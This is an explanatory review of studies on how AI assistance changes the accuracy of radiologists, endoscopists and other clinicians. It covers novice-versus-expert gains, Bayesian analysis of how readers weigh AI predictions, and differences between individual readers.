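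The mammography study by Goh and colleagues included nine junior residents, four senior residents in their final year of training and four consultants. With AI, sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior residents. The consultants' increase from 68.5% to 70.5% was not significant. Specificity stayed the same or rose slightly in all three groups, so the residents did not find more cancers simply by calling more mammograms positive.

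Senior residents gained 8.7 percentage points in this study, while junior residents, the least experienced group, gained 4.7, even though the two groups had started at about the same level. It is unclear whether junior residents gained more than consultants. Only the junior residents' gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differ. The difference is 2.7 points, and the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 5 points if the two estimates are independent. The evidence that senior residents gained more than consultants is stronger, with a difference of 6.7 points and a margin of about 6.

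*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviews research published since 2021. It reports large gains in sensitivity for emergency physicians and junior radiology residents, small to moderate gains for general radiologists, and minimal gains for radiologists who specialise in bones and joints. For these specialists, the main benefits were speed and help with rare or easily missed injuries. "Large", "small to moderate" and "minimal" are the reviewers' judgements. They did not pool the results or formally score the quality of each study, and they note that many studies used test sets with an unusually high share of fractures.

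The benefit also depended on the part of the body, and was greatest for hips and limbs. For neck injuries on X-rays, the AI was less sensitive than experienced radiologists and brought only limited benefit. Inexperienced readers therefore gain a lot only if the AI is good at the task.

In a study by Fujisawa and colleagues, AI assistance brought both novices and experts closer to the AI's own accuracy. The five novices and three experts had to recognise tumours as well as normal and diseased pancreatic tissue on ultrasound. Novices' accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.0% and experts' from 84.2% to 88.0%, while the AI alone scored 88.4%. Each novice had already performed more than 100 supervised examinations.

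In the tumour task, AI raised novices' sensitivity from 76.8% to 88.7%. The experts had already found 93.6% of the tumours without help, slightly more than the AI's 92.5%, and their sensitivity did not improve. They did raise fewer false alarms with AI, a benefit that measuring sensitivity alone would have missed.

### How much depends on a few readers

Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, had five doctors read 82 hip X-rays of children under eight, first alone and then, four weeks later, with AI. The two senior radiologists' AUCs rose only slightly, from 0.862 to 0.873 and from 0.874 to 0.886. The other three readers' average AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.818. They call these three readers "junior", but only one was a junior radiologist and the other two were emergency physicians, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seniority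 from that of specialty.

Only 26 of the X-rays showed a fracture. The junior radiologist found 19 of them alone and 22 with AI, while the two emergency physicians improved from 18 to 20 and from 17 to 21. One senior radiologist found 22 and the other 23, with or without AI. The AI alone found 21, fewer than either of them, so it is not surprising that it didn't raise their sensitivity.

This study's statistics also warrant caution. Huo and colleagues report a *p* value of 0.034 for the junior radiologist's three extra fractures, using McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. A net gain of three cases can't produce a *p* value below 0.08 in that test, even if no answer got worse. They acknowledge that they did not use a full MRMC analysis, which limits how far the study's results apply to other doctors.

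Other recent studies have similar limits. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three spine surgeons judged skeletal maturity on 50 X-rays. With AI, a senior surgeon's accuracy rose from 86% to 88%, which is one more X-ray judged correctly, while two junior surgeons improved from 78% to 88% and from 72% to 86%. The three surgeons scored almost the same with AI, but one senior surgeon can't represent senior surgeons in general.

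Some studies include no experts for comparison. *Histopathology Images‐Based Deep Learning Prediction of Histological Types in Endometrial Cancer* tested AI assistance on two junior pathologists, whose accuracy rose from 78.0% to 92.7% and from 79.6% to 94.8%. The first pathologist's assisted results can't all be correct as printed, because accuracy has to lie between sensitivity and specificity, which the paper lists as 87.9% and 88.0%.

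Data on experts are also scarce in chest imaging. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies in which radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans, gives a sensitivity gain of 17.4 percentage points for juniors and 11 for seniors. But the senior figure comes from a single study, and the other studies defined "junior" in different ways. The meta-analysis includes a warning against treating the difference as evidence that juniors benefit more.

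### When seniors gain as much or more

In *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy*, a senior neuroradiologist's AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.763 with AI, while a junior's rose from 0.647 to 0.678. The senior gained more, but the study had only one reader at each level and the confidence intervals were wide. With AI, the senior got five more of the 86 patients right and the junior got four more.

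With AI, the senior's sensitivity and specificity were identical to those of the AI alone. The senior may have adopted the AI's answers, though equal rates don't prove that the answers matched for every patient. The junior would have gained much more by copying the AI, but found no additional cases of brain swelling and improved only by raising fewer false alarms. One would expect the opposite if juniors always deferred to AI more than seniors.

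AI doesn't always narrow the gap between junior and senior readers. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a senior radiologist had significantly higher specificity than a junior one both with and without AI. The junior's median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and the senior's from 89 to 103.

Which group gains most can also depend on how researchers measure the gain. *Artificial intelligence-powered copilots for precision diagnosis and surgical assessment* (2025) covers three junior, three mid-level and three senior pathologists who classified the growth patterns of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. With AI, juniors' accuracy rose from 85.9% to 94.7%, mid-level pathologists' from 92.1% to 97.4% and seniors' from 93.9% to 100%. Juniors gained the most percentage points, but AI removed all of the seniors' errors,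 compared with about 62% of the juniors' and 67% of the mid-level pathologists'. Percentage points better reflect how many more patients get a correct diagnosis, though the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison when one group has few errors left to correct.

### Why novices might gain more

The simplest explanation is that novices have more room to improve. Goh and colleagues suggest this and also mention regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually low score to rise on a second measurement. Regression probably explains little of their result, because they grouped radiologists by stage of training, not by their first-session scores.

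How much a reader gains from AI depends more on how far she scores below the AI than on how far she scores below perfect. Suppose a novice, like the hypothetical doctor described earlier, scores 80 alone while the AI scores 90. If she adopts half of the useful corrections and half of the harmful ones, she improves by 5 points. An expert who scores 90 alone gains nothing by doing the same, because useful and harmful corrections are equally common for her. She gains nothing even though she trusts the AI just as much as the novice does and is no worse at telling when it is right.

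More generally, if a reader adopts the same share *p* of useful and harmful corrections, then:

gain in accuracy = *p* × (AI's accuracy − reader's unassisted accuracy)

Dividing the gain by the gap between reader and AI therefore gives a rough measure of how far the reader moved towards the AI's level. The table applies this to three of the studies. For mammography, the AI's accuracy has to be calculated from Goh and colleagues' counts of disagreements between readers and AI. These counts, together with the assisted readers' sensitivity and specificity, imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and raised 23 false alarms. The figures for all three groups of radiologists give the same result.

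| Task | Readers | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Junior residents | 75.8% | 78.9% | 85.2% | 33% |
| Mammography | Senior residents | 76.1% | 80.4% | 85.2% | 47% |
| Mammography | Consultants | 82.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 55% |
| Pancreatic tissue | Novices | 82.1% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 78% |
| Pancreatic tissue | Experts | 84.2% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 90% |
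| Pancreatic tumours | Novices | 78.7% | 86.4% | 86.7% | 96% |
| Pancreatic tumours | Experts | 74.6% | 79.6% | 86.7% | 41% |
| Brain swelling | Junior | 67.4% | 72.1% | 80.2% | 37% |
| Brain swelling | Senior | 74.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 100% |

In mammography, junior residents gained almost twice as many percentage points as consultants but closed a smaller share of their gap. Novices also gained more points than experts in recognising pancreatic tissue, but again closed a smaller share of their gap. In both tasks, the novices' lower starting point is enough to explain their larger gain. These shares are imprecise, especially for consultants, whose gain was not significant and whose gap was already small.

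The tumour task is different because the novices were more accurate than the experts before either group used AI. The experts had more room to improve overall, but they closed less than half of the gap. They may have kept overriding the AI when it classified an image as normal because they read cautiously.

Novices may also gain more because they are more willing to defer to the AI, which is reasonable if it is much more accurate than they are. In the hip fracture study, the three less experienced readers' confidence rose by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale, while the senior readers' confidence hardly changed. This is consistent with novices deferring more, but their confidence could also have risen because the AI confirmed their own answers.

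The mammography counts don't show that junior residents deferred to the AI more than consultants did. When the AI had correctly flagged a cancer, junior residents still called the patient healthy in 28% of readings and consultants in 20%. When the AI raised a false alarm, junior residents agreed with it in about 13% of readings and consultants in 14%. However, these are final answers, which depend partly on what each radiologist would have said without AI.

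The third explanation is that the AI's mistakes may overlap more with experts' mistakes than with novices'. An AI can correct a clinician only on cases that it gets right and the clinician gets wrong. If it made the same mistakes as experts but different ones from novices, it would help novices more.

Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning ensemble models for CT-based differentiation*, compared an experienced radiologist with an AI on 55 tumours at the base of the spine. Each classified 44 correctly, but they made different mistakes. The AI missed 4 malignant tumours and raised 7 false alarms, while the radiologist missed 7 malignant tumours and raised 4 false alarms. A weighted average of their ratings had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.855 for the radiologist and 0.810 for the AI, but it classified only one more patient correctly than either did alone.

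Six radiologists at three levels of experience also read the same cases, and their results suggest that this kind of AI can help both novices and experts. All six improved with AI, and juniors improved the most. A reader who is already as accurate as the AI can't improve by following it indiscriminately, so any real improvement among the seniors would require them to pick out its better suggestions. But the radiologists always read the cases without AI first and with it four weeks later, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

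There is little evidence that AI errors differ more from novices' errors than from experts'. Huo and colleagues describe the errors of doctors and AI as complementary, with the AI more likely to mistake normal growth for a fracture and doctors more likely to miss a subtle one. But in their examples, both the doctors and the AI made both kinds of error, and the AI made five of each. To test whether the difference is larger for novices, researchers would have to report, for novices and experts separately, how many cases only the AI got right and how many only the reader got right.

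### What a comparison of groups can't separate

Novices and experts differ in their starting accuracy, their willingness to defer to AI and the kinds of mistakes they make. Any of these differences could explain a larger average gain among novices. Studies could separate the explanations by comparing novices and experts who are equally accurate on the same cases without AI, or by recording first opinions and counting how many useful and harmful corrections each group adopts.

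Some of the apparent extra benefit of AI for novices may also come from practice, because the AI session always came second in the mammography and hip fracture studies, and trainees are likely to learn more than consultants between sessions. The pancreas study balanced the order, and its novices gained only about one percentage point more than its experts in recognising tissue and about three more in finding tumours. But it had only eight readers, too few to tell whether the balanced order explains these small differences.

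"Junior" and "senior" also mean different things in different studies. One of the junior readers in the hip fracture study had five years of experience, as did one of the junior spine surgeons. In the lung nodule study that supplied the figure for seniors, a radiologist with five years of experience counted as senior.

Even when a group average is well measured, some novices may not benefit from AI. In the pancreas study, the novices improved as a group, but one reader became less sensitive to pancreatic tissue with AI. In larger experiments, experience was a poor predictor of how much an individual radiologist gained.

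## An experiment on how radiologists weigh AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment with 227 radiologists to test whether doctors give AI predictions too little weight or can't tell when they are right. Most reader studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only final answers. The researchers asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no diagnoses, and compared them with what the radiologist's own reading and the AI's prediction together supported. The August 2026 version of their paper reports that AI predictions changed the radiologists' answers but did not make them more accurate on average.

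### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Agarwal and colleagues compared four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and described in 2019. It used only the image and gave a probability for each finding on a list. The radiologists moved a slider to give their own probability for each finding, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity (a patch where something other than air seems to fill the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem in the heart or the middle of the chest), two broad findings that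 Agarwal and colleagues had registered in advance.

They ran the experiment in three versions, because each way of repeating a reading has a drawback.

| Version | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition | No patient read both with and without AI |
| Four sessions | 33 | 60 patients, each in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Memory of earlier readings |
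| Two passes | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | AI always comes with a second look |

Radiologists' memory of earlier sessions doesn't seem to have affected the results much. In the four-session version of the experiment, radiologists moved their assessments towards an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Before starting, the radiologists watched a video, read about the AI's published performance, looked at 50 sample X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how much AI helped them. The participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally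 read the same X-rays for patient care, so they were probably making a normal effort.

### The average effects

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 for the two main findings together, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unassisted answers with the AI's predictions reached 0.88. Most radiologists could therefore have improved by copying the AI, and slightly more by combining its predictions with their own judgement.

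With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 21.2 percentage points. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced this gap by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 4.6), but it did not bring the radiologists closer to the panel of five specialists that set the reference standard. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 100% if the finding is present and 0% if it is absent. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. The intervals below were calculated from the published standard errors.

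| Information added | Change in average error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI predictions | +0.3 | −0.5 to +1.1 |
| Clinical history | −0.9 | −1.7 to −0.1 |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.1 | −0.9 to +1.1 |

The experiment was large enough for this null result to be informative. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to AI, assistance would reduce error by only half a point, or about 2% of the average error. Readings with AI also took about 6 seconds longer, on top of an average of 154 seconds.

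*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists with a different measure of accuracy. It included all 15 findings that had AI predictions and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of about one answer in 200. The two analyses are compatible because moving from 55% to 45% can turn a wrong answer into a right one while hardly changing the average distance from the panel's answers.

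### How much depends on the panel

The AI's lead over most radiologists depends on whose answers are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues scored each radiologist against the average answer of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Its relative performance also varied by finding. With the panel's answers as the standard, it beat 89% of radiologists at recognising atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) but only 43% at recognising pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

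The null result for AI is more robust. Across six alternative analyses, estimates of AI's effect ranged from a 0.6-point reduction in error to a 1.9-point increase. Some suggest slight harm and one suggests a slight benefit, but none supports a large improvement.

The evidence that clinical history helps is weaker. The panel members saw the history when they made their judgements, so a radiologist who had also seen it was more likely to agree with them. Under the alternative standards, having the history reduced error by 1.4 points when the standard came from participants who had seen the history, but did not reduce it when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. The history may still be useful to radiologists, but this experiment can't establish how much it improves their accuracy.

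### When AI helped and when it harmed

The average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI put the probability of a finding close to 0%, radiologists who saw the prediction agreed with the panel more. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, they agreed with the panel less and made more wrong follow-up decisions. Confident predictions that a finding was present were too rare to give a clear result.

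Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's unassisted answer. AI helped when she had been uncertain and harmed when she had been confident that the finding was absent. This comparison is weaker evidence, because some of the pattern would probably appear without AI. A radiologist who has given a healthy patient a 2% chance of having the finding has almost no room to improve on a second reading, so any random change is likely to make her answer worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction is the same for both readings.

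The harm from uncertain predictions is surprising. More information should not make a rational person's decisions worse on average, since she can ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistake in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion.

### Bayes' rule with adjustable weights

Suppose a radiologist has studied an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%. Then she sees the AI's prediction. Bayes' rule says how far she should move, and is simplest with odds, which divide the chance of disease by the chance of no disease. Her 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

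odds after seeing the AI = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given AI prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. If the ratio is 9, a patient's odds of having the disease rise from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to 2.25 (69%).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and makes it possible to give each part its own weight. Agarwal and colleagues use an equation of this kind that goes back to the economist David Grether:

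log(odds after) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds before)

Here *b* is the weight on the AI's information and *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own. The equation is Bayes' rule when the likelihood ratio is correct and both weights are 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger.

The likelihood ratio depends on what the radiologist already knows. Suppose that 63% of all patients with the disease get a high AI score, compared with 7% of those without it, which gives a ratio of 9. This radiologist has noticed a white patch on the X-ray, which raises the AI's score whether or not the patient has the disease. Among patients with such a patch, perhaps 75% of those with the disease and 25% of those without it get a high score. The ratio for her patient is then only 3, because the AI's score partly reflects the patch she has already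 seen. The correct odds of disease are therefore 0.75, a probability of 43%.

A radiologist who uses 9 in both situations shows signal dependence neglect, which means she treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own even though both are based partly on the same patch. The table shows the probability she reaches when she starts from 20%.

| How she treats the AI's signal | AI adds new evidence (true ratio 9) | AI partly repeats hers (true ratio 3) |
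|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 69% | 43% |
| As a ratio of 9, at full weight | 69% | 69% |
| As a ratio of 9, at half weight | 43% | 43% |

Giving the AI half weight means taking the square root of the ratio, which turns 9 into 3. A radiologist who does this says 43% in both cases. That is far too low when the AI's evidence is new, but exactly right when it repeats hers, because her two mistakes, underweighting the AI and ignoring the overlap, cancel out. Persuading her to trust the AI more would improve her answer in the first case but worsen it in the second, unless she also learned to recognise the overlap.

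### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose the radiologist recommends follow-up when the probability exceeds 30%. Her initial estimate is 20%, and the full evidence, including the AI prediction, supports 69%. If she uses the right likelihood ratio but gives it too little weight, her new estimate falls between the two. She then either crosses 30% and recommends follow-up, as the full evidence supports, or stays below it and makes the same decision as without AI. The advice can still mislead her about an individual patient, but it cannot make her decisions worse over many similar patients.

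Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a radiologist who gives her own opinion its full weight (*d* = 1). Overweighting has no such guarantee. If the true ratio is 3 and she gives it double weight, she treats it as 9, and her probability estimate rises to 69% instead of 43%. With a threshold of 50%, she would change a decision she should have left alone.

Ignoring the overlap can even make her change her estimate in the wrong direction. In another invented case, 15% of all patients have a disease, and 30% of patients with a certain AI prediction do. For the average patient, this prediction raises the probability of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But the radiologist had already estimated a 40% chance of disease for her patient. Patients who look that suspicious to her and do have the disease usually get a higher AI score than this one, so the prediction should lower her estimate.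 If its true likelihood ratio for her patient is 0.7, she should lower it to 32%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap raises her estimate instead, even if she gives the AI very little weight.

### The weights that fit the radiologists

To estimate the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used data from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from a radiologist's unassisted answers and the AI's predictions, and treated its output as the correct combined answer. They compared this with the radiologist's unassisted answer to get a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap. They calculated the ratio that ignores the overlap by comparing the disease rate among patients with a given AI prediction to the rate among all patients. They then tested which ratio better explained radiologists' answers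 with AI.

| What the radiologist takes into account | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on her own opinion (*d*) | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Overlap within the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Overlap, with other findings included | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The model without overlap fits much better than the others. Its standard errors imply 95% intervals of 0.22 to 0.30 for the weight on the AI and 0.86 to 0.90 for the weight on the radiologist's own opinion. A weight of 0.26 turns a likelihood ratio of 9 into one of about 1.8. With these weights, the radiologist who started at 20% would say 34%, which is below the right answer whether or not the AI's evidence is new. In the November 2025 version, Agarwal and colleagues used a different machine-learning method and found almost the same weights, 0.26 and 0.87.

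All three models give the AI less weight than the radiologist's own opinion, so the evidence for automation neglect holds whether or not radiologists ignored the overlap. But it depends on taking their stated probabilities at face value. Agarwal and colleagues also replaced each unassisted probability with how often the panel had found disease in cases given that probability. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, but its weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion, so the underweighting of AI almost disappeared.

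Part of the evidence for signal dependence neglect is that radiologists gave higher probabilities with AI than without it when the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%. Bayes' rule would have lowered their probabilities in this range, and so would a model with automation neglect alone. Agarwal and colleagues also divided readings into three groups, according to what a radiologist would do if they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. The intervals again come from the published standard errors.

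| Radiologist who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI (points) | Change predicted with automation neglect only | Change predicted with both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25% | −9.5 (−11.9 to −7.1) | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 (+2.4 to +4.0) | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 (+2.4 to +6.0) | −6.0 | +2.3 |

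The model with both mistakes correctly predicts which groups improve and which get worse, while the model with automation neglect alone predicts that every group improves. It predicts the sizes of the changes less well when both mistakes are included, especially in the first row, where the observed gain was about five times as large as predicted. The grouping also uses the radiologist's unassisted answer, so part of the difference between the rows could again come from random variation between two readings.

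A simpler explanation is that the AI's predictions were too high. In the version without repeats, its average prediction was about 31%, while the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. If the average covers the same two findings, the AI predicted disease about twice as often as the panel found it. The AUC would not show this because it measures only how well the AI ranks cases. A radiologist who took a 40% prediction at face value might then raise her estimate for a patient whose real chance was closer to 20%, even if she made no mistake about overlap. None of the three models includes such a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the predictions meant.

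The weights describe the group as a whole, but 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI on the two main findings. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist working without AI or to the AI alone, and they support this with a simulation.

### Endoscopists who weighed AI advice better

The results of the colonoscopy experiment by Reverberi and colleagues were more favourable. Twenty-one endoscopists judged videos of the 504 growths, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. Ten were experts with at least five years of experience, and eleven had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. The endoscopists rated their own confidence in both sessions, and in the second they also rated how confident the AI seemed.

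The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with AI, a gain of between three and four correct diagnoses per hundred growths. After allowing for differences between endoscopists and between growths, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.39 times as high with AI (95% interval 1.28 to 1.51). Reverberi and colleagues describe this as seven correct diagnoses with AI for every five without it, but that treats odds as numbers of patients.

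The endoscopists followed the AI's advice more when it was right. With correct advice, their odds of being right were 3.48 times as high as without the AI (3.07 to 3.98), and with wrong advice they were 0.54 times as high (0.48 to 0.62). Non-experts gained more from the AI than experts did, with odds ratios of 1.61 and 1.15, and wrong advice harmed them less. Experts were more willing to accept an incorrect "adenoma" label, perhaps because leaving a dangerous growth in place is worse than removing a harmless one.

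Reverberi and colleagues call this behaviour "Bayesian-like" because the endoscopists gave more weight to whichever opinion seemed more reliable. The table shows the share of disagreements in which the endoscopists switched to the AI's diagnosis.

| Confidence | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist's own, without AI | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| AI's, as the endoscopist judged it | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |

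The endoscopists' own confidence made little difference. Even those who had been very confident deferred to the AI in 60% of disagreements. The AI's apparent confidence mattered much more, but endoscopists rated it in the same session as they gave their final diagnosis, so those who had decided to follow the AI may have rated it as more confident to match their decision. Still, the ratings were related to the AI's accuracy. The AI was right 67% of the time when it seemed to have very low confidence and 91% of the time when it seemed to have very high confidence.

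These results contradict the radiology experiment less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Reverberi and colleagues tested whether endoscopists moved more when the AI seemed reliable and less when they were sure of themselves. A radiologist with weights of 0.26 and 0.88 would do that too. Reverberi and colleagues did not estimate how far the endoscopists should have moved, or whether they allowed for the overlap between their own impression and the AI's, so the endoscopists could have made either of the radiologists' mistakes and still passed the test.

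The endoscopists nevertheless became more accurate and the radiologists did not, at least by the main measure. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Task.** The endoscopists made one choice about a growth that the software had already outlined in both sessions. The radiologists gave probabilities for many findings in each patient, most of them absent.
- **Display.** The endoscopists treated a label that kept changing as a sign of doubt. The radiologists saw a fixed percentage, which is more precise but misleading if the percentages are too high.
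- **AI quality.** The colonoscopy software was a medical device that gave the correct diagnosis in about 85% of cases in which it reached one, compared with 77% for the unassisted endoscopists. CheXpert's lead over the radiologists disappeared when other participants set the standard.
- **Reference standard.** Laboratory examination of the tissue decided who was right about the growths, so neither the endoscopists nor the AI gained anything by thinking like a panel of colleagues.
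- **Order.** The endoscopists always used the AI's diagnosis in the later session, so some of their gain may come from practice. Most of the radiologists worked through the conditions in random order.

Because all of these differ at once, the comparison can't show which one matters most. The claim that the endoscopists with AI outperformed the AI alone also depends on how the AI's unclear outputs are counted. If they count as errors, the AI scored 72.9% when the endoscopists interpreted its output and 79.3% when an automatic rule did, close to the endoscopists' 80.2%. If they are excluded, the AI scored about 85%, but the remaining cases were easier.

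### How far the radiology result extends

CheXpert dates from 2019 and worked with images of only 320 by 320 pixels. A much more accurate system could raise radiologists' accuracy even if they gave it the same low weight, though they would also miss a larger potential gain. The average effect of zero therefore doesn't predict the effect of a current system. The tendency to discount advice could be more general, but this experiment tested only one system.

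The radiologists saw a list of probabilities, with no marks on the image to show what the AI had reacted to, so it was hard for them to judge how far its evidence overlapped with their own. If the AI had outlined a patch that a radiologist had already noticed, she might have realised that its prediction was based on the same evidence as hers. An outline elsewhere would have shown her where to look again. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such outlines, so their results may not hold for software that marks lesions.

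The radiologists also had little opportunity to learn. The sample X-rays came with the AI's predictions, and the radiologists read between 30 and 120 cases with AI, depending on the version of the experiment. Practice alone didn't seem to help, since the effect of AI on accuracy showed no clear trend over the four sessions, which were at least two weeks apart. But Agarwal and colleagues describe no feedback on individual cases, and without it a radiologist can't easily find out when the AI is wrong.

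Radiologists may change how they use AI over a longer period. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. This looks like automation neglect that faded with experience, but some of the early rejections may have been correct, and the radiologists may have become more willing to accept wrong flags as well as right ones.

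## Differences between individual readers

An average effect near zero could mean that AI did not change anyone's accuracy, or that it helped some radiologists and harmed others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) investigated this with data from 140 of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, covering 324 patients and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. It also tested whether a radiologist's experience or skill predicts how much she will benefit from AI.

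### How much the effect varied

Yu and colleagues measured a radiologist's error as the distance, from 0 to 100 points, between her probability and the average probability given by the panel of five specialists. If the panel's average is 95% and she says 80%, her error is 15 points. The treatment effect is her average error without AI minus her average error with it, so a positive number means AI helped.

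Across all findings, the effect ranged from −1.295 points for the radiologist AI harmed most to 1.440 points for the one it helped most. These effects are small partly because most patients don't have most of the findings, and radiologists usually judge those cases correctly. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so a change of 1.4 points is at least a tenth of any radiologist's average error. For the broader question of whether an X-ray is abnormal, the effect ranged from −8.914 to 5.563.

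Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* quotes one of the study's senior authors as saying of radiologists who use AI that "some are helped while others are hurt by it". Testing that claim requires separating real differences between radiologists from luck.

### Shrinking the estimates

Most of the radiologists read only 30 patients with AI and 30 different patients without it. Even if AI had the same effect on everyone, some radiologists would get harder patients in the AI half, and AI would appear to have harmed them. The most extreme results in a group of 140 usually come from people who were very lucky or unlucky, so the raw range is wider than the real differences between radiologists.

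Yu and colleagues corrected for this with empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each radiologist's result towards the group average. The method first estimates how much of the variation between radiologists is due to chance, using the standard error of each person's result. Subtracting that from the total variance leaves *V*, the estimated variance of the true effects. If *S* is a radiologist's standard error, her new estimate is:

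shrunk effect = (*V* × measured effect + *S*² × group average) / (*V* + *S*²)

Suppose the average gain from AI assistance is 0, the true gains of individual readers have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one radiologist's measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. If her measured gain is 5 points, shrinking it toward the group average gives an estimated true gain of only 1 point. If she had read four times as many cases, the standard error would be 1 point and the estimate would be 2.5 points.

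The published ranges already include this shrinkage correction. Shrunk estimates vary less than the true effects, so the real differences between radiologists may be somewhat larger than those in the published ranges.

Yu and colleagues also split the radiologists at the median effect and found a highly significant difference between the upper half (0.472) and the lower half (−0.357). This test is not good evidence that radiologists differ, because sorting any set of numbers into a high half and a low half guarantees a difference. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the halves averaged 0.245 and 0.235, a negligible gap, yet the *p* value was about 0.0000000001. The variation that remains after subtracting chance is better evidence, although it is also an estimate.

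### Experience didn't predict the benefit

After the experiment, 136 of the radiologists answered questions about their background. Yu and colleagues' supplement gives the average effect of AI in each background group.

| Characteristic | Effect in first group | Effect in second group | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.204 (six or fewer) | −0.002 (more than six) | 0.38 |
| Chest subspecialty | 0.066 (no) | 0.121 (yes) | 0.81 |
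| Previous use of AI tools | −0.057 (no) | 0.138 (yes) | 0.47 |
| All three combined | 0.091 (predicted low benefit) | 0.070 (predicted high benefit) | 0.92 |

For the last row, a formula was fitted to half of the radiologists and used to predict which of the others would benefit most from AI assistance, and then the halves were swapped. The radiologists predicted to benefit more benefited slightly less than those predicted to benefit less.

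But the study can't rule out an advantage for less experienced radiologists. They gained 0.21 points more than the others, and the *p* value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.67. For comparison, the gap between the half that benefited most and the half that benefited least was 0.83. The interval therefore includes both no advantage and one that is large for this experiment.

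### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

Testing whether less accurate radiologists benefit more is harder because of regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points, and AI has no effect on either. In the unassisted test, one happens to get difficult patients and has an error of 12, while the other gets easy ones and has an error of 8. In the test with AI, both get patients of average difficulty and have an error of 10. AI then seems to have helped the first radiologist and hurt the second.

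A researcher who plotted benefit against unassisted error would find a slope of 1 in this example, meaning that each extra point of unassisted error seems to bring an extra point of benefit. When radiologists also differ in real skill, luck accounts for less of the variation and the false slope is smaller. If AI has no effect, the slope is:

false slope = variance due to luck / (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

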